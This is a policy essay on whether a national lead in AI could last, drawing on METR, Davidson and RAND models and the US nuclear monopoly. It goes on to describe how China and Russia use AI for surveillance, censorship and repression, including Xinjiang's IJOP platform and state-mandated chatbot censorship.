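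Fearon worries more about a crisis in which each side thinks the other may be about to strike. Governments that doubt their deterrent might plan to launch as soon as they detect an attack, or let junior commanders launch without further orders. These measures protect against a surprise attack but make accidental war more likely. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are especially concerned about countries with fewer resources and less experience of managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

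Horowitz expects states that are confident in their second strike to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces. If so, boasting about a coming AI "wonder weapon" could be dangerous even if the weapon never worked, because rivals might lose that confidence. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise see a serious danger in the belief that the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

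## Would a lead in AI last?

A lead in AI would probably fade, as most technological leads have, unless AI took over the work of improving AI. Even then, the leader might have to keep its discoveries from its rivals for years to stay ahead. But a state could use a lead of a few months to gain something its rivals could not later take away.

### AI that improves AI

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI. In the first country to achieve this, each improvement would speed up the next. MacAskill argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. His main reason is that the total amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the amount done by people. He expects computer science and mathematics to speed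 up more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

The best measurement so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to test scores for unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

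People still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, so this is not yet full recursive self-improvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave such answers little weight. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites an earlier METR study that measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff gave an average estimate of four times.

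Even if the staff were right, the company would not move 12 times faster. Suppose half the time on a project goes to writing code and half to waiting for experiments to run. Writing the code 12 times faster would make the project only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own index of test scores, which may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI can complete only much shorter research tasks than forecasts based on such tests imply. At OpenAI, the length of the tasks AI could complete also grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026.

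Progress can also accelerate without giving anyone a lasting lead. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI introduced this method with o1, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version within months.

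A leader can speed up without getting further ahead in time. Suppose a follower stays seven months behind while both sides double their speed. Seven months now bring as much progress as 14 did before, so the gap in ability doubles, but the follower still reaches each milestone seven months late. The delay grows only if AI speeds up the leader's research more than the follower's. METR studied only Anthropic, so it did not measure whether Chinese developers have sped up too.

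Anthropic seems to think rivals could catch up. It removed much of the evidence from METR's public report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that the company had planned to make its AI harder to steal by the time it was making two years of progress in one year. If publishing those causes would let rivals catch up, the lead depends heavily on secrecy.

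Forecasters disagree about how soon AI research could run without people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research that year at somewhat below 50%.

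### Outgrowing everyone else

A country with better AI might also use it to build a much bigger economy. Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether a country could grow to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone.

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks AI and robots could change this. A country could spend its output on more AI workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would then keep getting faster. He illustrates this with the equation:

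Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting output, t is time, and k determines how strongly size speeds up growth. The equation describes an economy whose growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. At t = 1/(kY₀) the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and output becomes infinite. A real economy would hit physical limits before this "blow-up", so the equation is only useful for the period leading up to it.

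If two economies start at sizes 60 and 40 and neither trade nor copy each other's technology, the smaller is only two thirds of the way to its blow-up when the larger reaches its own.

| Time elapsed, as a share of the time to the larger economy's blow-up | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 6 to 1 |
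| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 51 to 1 |

The smaller economy almost triples but ends up with 2% of the combined output. Most of the divergence comes at the very end, so an early lead could look harmless for a long time, and the result depends on growth becoming extremely fast. Davidson says output would have to double every couple of years, and he thinks it might eventually double in weeks. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

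Countries that trade freely grow together, so a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world if the rest traded with each other. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks an AI boom comparable to Britain's industrial revolution could raise that share to about 70%, and that China might also pass 50% if it led in AI. But the United States and its allies already have more than half, so an authoritarian bloc would start with less than half.

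No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that every advanced chip factory depends on. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country that produced more than half of world output before would still do so afterwards, and if it grew fast enough, it could recover the loss within a few years or less. It could also withdraw from trade gradually. But the losses might not be equal. China already can't buy ASML's best machines, so a complete break would probably hurt its AI industry more than America's.

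He takes diffusion, the spread of technology from its developer to rivals, much more seriously. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. Rivals can take apart any chip or robot they can buy, and even an announcement can help them. OpenAI made o1's method easier to reproduce when it published a graph showing that the model improved as it used more computing power on each answer.

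The leading country would also want to use its AI abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. Davidson imagines American AI teaching German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop AI technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc extending today's chip restrictions to outgrow authoritarian countries, the reverse of the danger Amodei describes. An authoritarian government might find it easier to order its companies not to sell abroad. But Chinese developers currently give away many of their best models, and China would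 lose a lot of export income if it stopped those sales.

A bloc might also hesitate to leave others behind because of the precedent it would set. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this would deter a single country, whose government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

### Copying at human speed

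Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates the spread of technology to other countries, because spying, leaks and reverse engineering happen at human speed. Suppose AI makes research in the leading country 100 times faster, while engineers elsewhere still need six months to copy a new machine. By the time they finish, the leader has made what would once have been 50 years of progress, and the machine is obsolete. Stealing secrets would also get harder once AI did the research, since few people would know them.

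Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying about as much as inventing. Kokotajlo agrees that it would if their AI were equally good, but he expects AI six months behind to be far slower at such work during an intelligence explosion. They also disagree about what happens once AI research slows down again. If building robots and factories then takes many years, the followers will have time to get equally good AI and compete. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have built too much by then for them to catch up.

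The argument is weak at the speed METR measured. If the leader is moving twice as fast as before, a follower that takes six months to copy its work falls behind by only a year of progress at the old pace. Stealing a finished model would also solve the follower's problem, because the follower would then have the AI that was doing the leader's research.

### RAND's model of a widening gap

In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models when a lead fades and when it grows. He defines a decisive economic advantage as one that reinforces itself and leaves the follower no realistic way to restore the balance in time. The term refers to income and does not imply that the leader can conquer anyone.

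Sytsma tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in AI quality, in how widely their economies use AI, and in the hardware available to run it. Some versions add a gap in other kinds of capital. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware, but the follower's copying and investment tend to close each gap.

When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, two equations describe the contest (with the notation slightly simplified):

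dx/dt = λx + βz and dz/dt = ρx + σz

Here x is the gap in AI quality and z is the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. If λ is negative, the quality gap tends to close by itself. At λ = −0.14, for example, it halves about every five years. If λ is positive, the gap widens by itself, which is how Sytsma represents recursive self-improvement. σ is the equivalent rate for the gap in use, and Sytsma assumes it is always negative. β measures how strongly wider use improves the AI, and ρ measures how strongly better AI increases use.

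The lead can grow even when λ and σ are both negative, provided that βρ is greater than λσ. If λ and σ are both −0.2, λσ is 0.04, so the lead fades when β and ρ are both 0.1 (βρ = 0.01) but grows when both are 0.9 (βρ = 0.81). A hardware shortage can slow that growth by limiting how widely the leader uses its AI. But if the leader spends its extra income on hardware quickly enough, the shortage eventually limits only the follower.

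Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of three to 24 months. In about a fifth, the two sides returned to parity. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the rest, the gap was widening, but so slowly that the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years.

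A longer head start made the leader more likely to reach a hundredfold advantage. When investment responded quickly, this happened in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a two-year one. But the share of runs that returned to parity hardly changed, because in this model the feedbacks determine whether a lead lasts.

Of the 2,024 runs that ended with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included recursive self-improvement. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two through wider use alone. Sytsma's short article on the study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to reach the gap of about ten years with recursive self-improvement and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

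These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma picked λ at random from between −0.3 and 0.5, which meant that roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed recursive self-improvement from the start. Nearly 80% of those ended with a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The upper limit of 0.5 also assumes that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives copying by rivals, and how much survives is much of what Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about. The simulations are therefore more useful for showing how much depends on recursive self-improvement than for estimating how likely dominance is.

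The article suggests that China could gain an advantage without the best models, because it is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale. Judging by the simulations, this route seems unlikely to lead to overwhelming dominance, though it could produce a smaller lead. This route would also require many more chips than China has now.

The model leaves out allies and third countries. It also assumes that AI can do all human work and stays under control. Finally, it assumes that catching up never gets easier as the gap widens, although a follower that is further behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that changing this last assumption could lead to a very large but limited gap instead of one that grows forever.

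### Acting early

Sytsma also tested ways the follower could respond. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and ability to build more hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

When the follower waited to act until the leader was five times as rich, the strongest version of denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without recursive self-improvement, but only 12% of cases with it. Containment worked in 19% of cases without recursive self-improvement and under 1% of cases with it. Starting denial earlier raised its success rate in cases with recursive self-improvement to about 25%.

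Early action works better because the gap compounds. If the leader's income advantage grows by 26% a year, it reaches 100 to 1 in 20 years. If the follower acts in year three, when the leader is twice as rich, and cuts that growth to 12% a year, the gap in year 20 is about 14 to 1. A follower that waited until year ten, when the leader was ten times as rich, would have to cut the growth to under 4% a year to get the same result.

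Denial does badly against recursive self-improvement partly because Sytsma assumes that even the strongest version lowers λ by only 0.06, when λ can be as high as 0.5. A policy that stopped the leader's research would do better, but it might look like an act of war. Acting early also means acting on poor evidence. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and still could not say whether progress was 1.3 times or three times as fast as before, and a foreign government would know much less.

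### Four years with the only atomic bomb

Britain tried to keep its industrial machinery to itself and failed. The American nuclear monopoly is a closer comparison, because the lead was in a weapon. It lasted from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. American intelligence had thought the most likely date was 1953.

The monopoly did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union. In those four years, Moscow tightened its control over Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. It also rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control.

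How quickly the Soviet Union copied the atomic bomb seems relevant to AI. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked, and spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on details of its design. AI developers also learn from knowing that something is possible, and a model's weights are much easier to move than a bomb factory.

The shortage of bombs may be relevant too. The United States had at most a few dozen in the first two years after the war, and it was unclear whether these would have been enough to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union. A state with a new AI-designed weapon might face the same delay between inventing it and having enough of it.

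But atomic bombs did not help scientists design better bombs, so having them first did not help the United States extend its lead. This is the biggest difference from AI, though it matters only if recursive self-improvement happens and rivals can't copy the results. At ten times the normal pace of progress, a lead of under five months would represent as much progress as those four years. The leader's generals and diplomats would still have to decide at human speed how to use that lead.

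A dictator with a nuclear monopoly might not have worried about public opinion as American leaders did, so the American case is weak evidence about what an authoritarian state would do with a lead in AI. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack in 1945. The United States, Russia and China all have them now, so a state with a comparable lead in AI would face much better protected rivals.

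### Using a short lead for a permanent gain

The United States might have made its four-year nuclear monopoly permanent if it had used that time to prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb. A state with a short lead in AI could similarly try to stop its rivals from ever catching up. Kokotajlo expects the first group with superintelligent AI to look for ways to slow the others down while it builds up its own industry. It might, for example, sabotage their datacentres or corrupt their research. If it succeeded, a six-month lead could grow to several years.

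A state can also keep territory it seized during a temporary lead after that lead is gone. If China used an advantage in AI to take Taiwan, it would not have to give the island back when American AI caught up. The United States would have to fight another war to reverse the result. China might not capture the island's chip factories intact, but it could still deprive its rivals of them.

The lead would have to last long enough for a state to use it. Nine months is a long time in AI research but a short time to build a drone fleet or prepare an invasion. A state could use better hacking tools almost immediately, however, so a brief lead is more dangerous if the state already has enough ships, missiles and drones and needs only better software.

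Davidson's own, more remote example is a country claiming most of the solar system's resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone else combined. If better technology gave a country 90% of world output, the others would catch up once that country reached the limits of what technology could do. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, it would keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country could claim a larger share of those resources than its share of world output, since the others would have strong reasons to resist.

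## How do authoritarian states use AI to watch, censor and punish?

China and Russia have used AI against their own people for years, mostly through cameras that recognise faces and databases that link a face to a name, a phone and a car. Officials still do most of the work after a person is identified. Language models are starting to take over some of the reading, sorting and report-writing, but there is little evidence yet of how much difference they make.

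### How surveillance leads to an arrest

States begin by collecting data. Cameras film the streets, and "wifi sniffers" record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Businesses also supply data. In Xinjiang, delivery firms, phone companies, hostels, long-distance bus lines and car rental companies must register their customers' real identities.

Software then has to identify the people in the pictures. A face recognition program turns each face into a list of numbers, and photos of the same person give similar lists. It compares the face on camera with stored identity photos and reports a match if the difference is small enough. Allowing a larger difference helps the program recognize people in poor light but also makes it wrongly match more strangers. Even a very accurate program makes mistakes with a large database. If it wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million,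 a search through ten million photos will produce about ten false matches.

Other data helps to settle such cases, so police want everything about a person in one file. In China, the national identity card number links the records. *The party's AI*, a study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reports that during the 2022 protests against COVID lockdowns, police went to the homes of protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer. Police had combined face recognition cameras with phone trackers and biometric databases.

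The system then checks each file against a watch list or a set of rules and alerts an officer if it finds a match. In 2020, the newspaper of China's Ministry of Public Security described a system in Hangzhou that recognised a fugitive on the street. Officers arrested him within 17 minutes. This was an easy case because the police already knew whom they wanted. The authorities in Xinjiang set out to do something much harder, which was to pick out people who had not done anything yet.

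### The Xinjiang platform

Police in Xinjiang use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Human Rights Watch (2019) spent about a year reverse engineering the mobile app that connects officers to it, with help from a German security company. The report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, describes a version of the app from November 20, 2017. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so they learned what instructions officers received through the app but much less about how the central system selected targets.

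The app had fields for a person's height to the centimetre, blood type, car colour, bank account, relatives, religious practice and political affiliation. Officials typed in much of this during home visits, for which the government had sent out 200,000 people since 2014. Other data arrived automatically from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, petrol stations and, apparently, parcel deliveries. Some checkpoints had gates that secretly recorded the identifying numbers of people's phones.

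Much of what the system flagged was ordinary behaviour. These are some of the triggers Human Rights Watch found, with the questions an officer then had to answer.

| What the system noticed | What the officer had to find out |
|---|---|
| Unusual electricity use | Whether the person had bought appliances, was renovating, farmed, or owned suspicious tools |
| Someone other than the registered owner buying petrol for a car | Whether the driver had borrowed or bought it |
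| A phone, identity card or car that had gone "off-grid" | Why the system had lost track of it |
| A long stay abroad | The reasons for the trip and the person's foreign contacts |
| A relative with a new phone number | Why the relative had changed it |

The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around censorship. Giving money to a mosque or preaching without permission could count against someone, but most of the triggers did not mention religion or ethnicity.

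A household that used too much electricity would trigger an "investigative mission". An officer received the meter reading and the dates, questioned the residents, chose an explanation from a menu and decided whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, the app's code allowed three responses: collecting more information, holding the person for questioning, or arresting them immediately.

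The consequences could be severe. One woman told Human Rights Watch that police had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He said the phone had come with the app installed, and she sent him the receipt, but the authorities soon took him to a political education camp. Another man, who had previously been detained and thought the police had cleared him, set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall. Police advised him to stay away from public places.

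Most of the platform's visible rules were very simple. For example, if the driver was not the car's registered owner, the system prompted an officer to investigate. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system did anything more sophisticated. AI helped to recognise faces and number plates, but a fairly ordinary database could have applied the rules.

A better algorithm would still have produced many false positives, which are harmless people or messages flagged as threats. Suppose 1,300 of Xinjiang's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, or one in 10,000, were planning violence. A system that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag about 1,290 plotters and 130,000 harmless people.

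Such a list would be of little use to police who had to prove their cases in an independent court, but the authorities in Xinjiang seem to have been much less concerned about proof. Officers had official instructions that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and Ryan and colleagues report that police had orders to follow the platform without question even though early versions misidentified people. Human Rights Watch doubts that finding real terrorists was a central aim.

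The errors did create a lot of work for officials. One complained that colleagues' eyes were "tired and reddened" from keeping up with the work the system generated. Amodei expects AI to free autocrats from relying on people who might refuse their orders. The Xinjiang platform relied on huge numbers of officials, but it also scored them on how well they completed their tasks, which must have made it harder for them to quietly do nothing.

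The detailed evidence is now nine years old. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), a news release about a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees, added evidence that the programme was selecting people for possible detention. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, include the platform among the surveillance systems that are still expanding, though they gathered most of their sources in summer 2025. The platform is probably still in use, but outsiders don't know whether the 2017 triggers still apply or whether newer AI has replaced the simple rules.

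### City brains, courts and prisons

The rest of China has less intrusive systems with a similar design. The "City Brain" in Shanghai's Pudong district was connected to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. It handles rubbish collection and parking as well as public security. One town in the district ordered software to spot illegally parked cars and gathering crowds, but its tender did not specify which crowds should trigger an alarm.

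Many local police forces announced in 2025 that they had added DeepSeek models to their systems. One county force in Gansu said its system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles. Officials were enthusiastic about DeepSeek at the time, so some announcements may reflect little actual use. Ryan and colleagues think city brains are still at an early stage of using generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. They think the technology is probably most useful for making sense of all the data and helping officials act quickly.

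AI also affects what happens after an arrest. Shanghai's "206 System", built by the company iFlyTek, combines records from police, prosecutors and courts. It helps decide whether a suspect should be detained before trial, using more than 50 variables that include occupation, assets and credit history. Two academics with inside access found that prosecutors told defendants only the final recommendation. The defence did not learn what data the system used or how accurate it was.

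Shanghai prosecutors also have a language model that recommends charges and sentences. Prosecutors who want to be more lenient than the model, by seeking probation when it recommends prison or dropping a case when it recommends charges, have to explain why and send a form to a superior.

In Fujian, prison authorities say they are using DeepSeek to combine prisoners' communications, family background and risk assessments, and to predict their behaviour. A prison in Guangzhou introduced a face recognition roll call that flagged inmates who looked angry, so that a psychologist could intervene. Authorities could use such a system to punish people for their facial expressions, which are not a very reliable guide to what they feel.

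### What language models add

Older censorship software looked for banned words. A filter that blocks "June 4", the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, will miss "May 35th", which Chinese internet users have long written instead. It may also block a message about a dentist's appointment on June 4. Adding every new substitute to the list takes time, and people keep inventing them.

A language model can assess a whole post in context. Software first turns speech into text and extracts any words from images. The model then scores how likely the post is to break the rules. The platform can delete posts with high scores, show those in the middle to fewer people, and send doubtful ones to a human reviewer. A model can also summarise thousands of posts for an official who doesn't have time to read them.

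Baidu sells a censorship system of this kind, and Tencent and ByteDance have similar products. Chinese law makes every platform responsible for policing its users, so small companies have a good reason to buy one. The government has in effect created a market in which technology companies compete to make censorship cheaper.

The companies still need people to review content. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 advertisements for these jobs and found that employers wanted "political acumen" and an eye for new online trends. Most of the jobs were for recent graduates and typically paid 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Reviewers handle satire and coded speech, and report the software's mistakes so that engineers can improve the systems, which may eventually replace the reviewers.

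Language is another limit. DeepSeek and most other commercial models are poor at Uyghur and Tibetan because serving so few speakers brings little profit. Instead, the state is funding a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing, founded in 2023, to develop models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The laboratory wants to use them to monitor public opinion in China and in other countries where people speak these languages. If it succeeds, minorities will lose some of the protection their languages have given them online.

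### What OpenAI has seen

Some of the most specific evidence about language models in surveillance comes from people who used ChatGPT to help with such work. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of users, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool to monitor foreign social media. The tool was supposed to find calls to protest about human rights in China and pass them to the Chinese authorities. One user also had ChatGPT fix the tool's code, which mostly used a small, freely available model from Meta, an American company.

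OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". It would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning when certain people travelled. The proposal resembles the Xinjiang platform's rules about movement, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone built the model. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports that more accounts, again probably from China, sought help designing social media monitoring systems.

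*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the CCP. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the teams' own computers. The teams used AI to help with monitoring, profiling and translation.

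Much of what the reports described was old-fashioned harassment. Operators spread a fake obituary of one dissident, and some posed as American immigration officials to warn another dissident that their public statements had broken the law. OpenAI found online posts that matched several of the reports' claims, including the obituary. Some of the work achieved very little. The videos on one YouTube channel attacking the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi had at most four views each when investigators checked.

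OpenAI sells AI and campaigns for what it calls "democratic AI", so these reports suit its message. They also cover only people who used an American service for this work. OpenAI can't see how police use models they run themselves, so its reports can't show how common such surveillance is. The users may also have exaggerated, since they were writing sales pitches and reports for their bosses.

### Censorship inside the chatbot

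China requires chatbots to censor their own answers. Under a national standard issued in 2025, developers must remove any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable". They must also test the finished model on questions from 31 categories of risk. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, such as those that challenge "core socialist values". It must also refuse fewer than 5% of the questions it should answer, so that a developer cannot pass the test with a model that refuses everything.

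The forbidden questions cover much more than calls for revolution. For example, a companion set of test questions includes how to plan a peaceful demonstration and how citizens can lawfully criticise government policy.

Ryan and colleagues tested whether this censorship extends to pictures. They gave photographs on 12 sensitive topics, including Tiananmen Square and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, to models from four Chinese companies and to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked what each picture meant. The Chinese models refused more often and left out more of the politically important details. Alibaba's Qwen showed the strongest signs of censorship. DeepSeek's results were harder to interpret because its model was small and may not have recognised the images. GPT-5 also toned down some answers, while Gemini was the most open.

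The models refused especially often when the researchers reached them through Singapore-based companies, which suggests that some of the filtering happens outside the model. But they also refused through American providers, so some of the filtering must come from training. When the researchers asked about Tiananmen pictures in English, most models gave similar answers, but their answers differed more in Chinese.

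Users can tell that something is missing when a model refuses to answer, but not when it describes a famous protest as a crowd in a square. Fergus Ryan, who led the ASPI study, calls this "informational gaslighting" in a CIVICUS interview about the research, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). People who download an open model can retrain it to answer more freely, but people using an official app in China can't.

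### Face recognition in the Moscow metro

Russia's best-known system is much narrower than Xinjiang's. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-sized cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing prison for protesting. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified Glukhin, and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

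In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. The Russian government had not admitted to using face recognition, but the court concluded that police had used it, partly because there was no other good explanation for how they found him so quickly. The judgment had little practical effect because Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent organization, in 2022 and no longer carried out the court's rulings.

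By 2022, police had used the metro's system, now called Sfera, to detain 141 people over protests, according to Sania and colleagues. The true number may be higher, because police don't always reveal how they found someone. Many past protesters also said that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, when no protest had yet taken place. A 2022 Russian law limits the use of biometric data but exempts the police and intelligence services.

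Moscow's police can find known protesters using photographs of them and cameras in places that people can hardly avoid, without keeping a file on everyone. A government with far less money and staff than China's could do the same.

### Who sells the technology

Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. The best measurement comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), for which the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues compiled a database of international AI deals. They counted 201 exports of face recognition from China and 128 from the United States. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy this technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. The economists found no such pattern in American AI exports or in China's exports of other advanced technologies.

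These purchases also tended to coincide with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. The cameras may not have caused the decline, since a government already becoming more repressive has more reason to buy them. A count of deals also treats a small trial the same as a citywide contract. And the data predates the spread of language models, which foreign police can often download for free without any deal to count.

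Companies in democracies have also sold to repressive governments. The American firm Thermo Fisher Scientific supplied DNA sequencers to the Xinjiang police while they were building a system to process residents' samples, though it said in 2019 that it would stop selling them in the region. The people behind the social media tool that OpenAI found could download Meta's model without buying anything from the company, and Meta had no way to take it back.

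## Does AI surveillance keep regimes in power?

AI surveillance seems to make protest less common in China, and the evidence for this is fairly good. There is very little evidence on whether it makes a regime last longer, and nobody has shown that it does. Less protest doesn't necessarily make a regime more secure, because most Chinese protests are about wages, land or pollution and don't threaten the party. A regime can also fall to a coup, which street cameras wouldn't reveal.

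### Face recognition and unrest in China

Comparing cities that have a lot of face recognition with cities that have little doesn't show whether the technology prevents protests, because police buy more of it where they expect unrest. A city with a lot of face recognition may have more protests than average even if the technology prevents some of them.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who also counted China's face recognition exports, used the weather to get around this problem in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They also found 28,023 contracts between face recognition companies and the police or other security agencies. One police department in Heilongjiang province had ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

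Weather affects whether people protest, but it doesn't depend on what software the local police own. It matters mainly on days when people elsewhere in China are already protesting, so the economists combined 18 weather measurements, such as rain, thunder and wind speed, with a record of whether there was unrest elsewhere that day. They used a statistical method called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted unrest, and from these they forecast how much unrest to expect in each city.

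They then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more face recognition. Leaving out a very small direct effect of the purchases, their main estimate is:

change in unrest = (0.92 − 0.23 × A) × W

W is how favourable the weather is to unrest, and A is how much AI the city's security agencies had bought by the previous quarter. Unrest, W and A are all measured in standard deviations from their averages. In a city with an average amount of police AI, a rise of one standard deviation in W raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a city with one standard deviation more police AI than average, the same rise in W raises unrest by only 0.69, a quarter less. When the economists looked at AI and high-resolution cameras together, the reduction was about half.

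AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run cities that like new technology. But unlike the weather, the purchases aren't random. Police who buy face recognition may also recruit more informants, for example. The main estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.12, so the data would fit a reduction of anything from almost nothing to about half.

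The economists also found that unrest led police to buy more AI in the following quarter. A year after buying it, police hired fewer new officers, and a larger share of those hires were for desk jobs. Companies that won their first police contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses. Repression therefore helps fund an industry that can then sell the police better tools.

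### Cameras, software and people

Cameras seem to achieve little without software to identify people. A conference paper from August 2026, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared their locations with 136,330 protests. In the most heavily watched places, cameras reduced protests within about 200 metres, but some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. The number of cameras in a city had no reliable effect on its total number of protests.

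Cities with face recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. A likely reason is that a camera discourages people from gathering in one square, while police can use the software to identify an organiser and visit them before the next protest.

Even with AI surveillance, someone still has to visit people in person. Chinese cities employ "grid workers", who monitor households in a small area and settle disputes. SSRC's *Under Watchful Eyes* describes more specialised jobs, including those of officers who watch former prisoners and past protesters. The work is tedious and sometimes risky, and officials have often avoided it.

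Many grid workers must now carry phones that track their movements, and must upload live photos to prove they are on patrol. The sociologist Han Zhang and his team studied this monitoring using 51,611 government contracts and found that protests fell in cities that introduced it, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). Some of the benefit a regime gets from digital surveillance may therefore come from watching its own employees.

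### More arrests and less welfare

A dictator can prevent revolt by arresting the people most likely to lead one, or by keeping everyone else reasonably content with welfare and public services. Arrests are cheaper, but the police have to know whom to arrest. The political scientist Xu Xu therefore expected better surveillance to lead to more arrests and less generous welfare.

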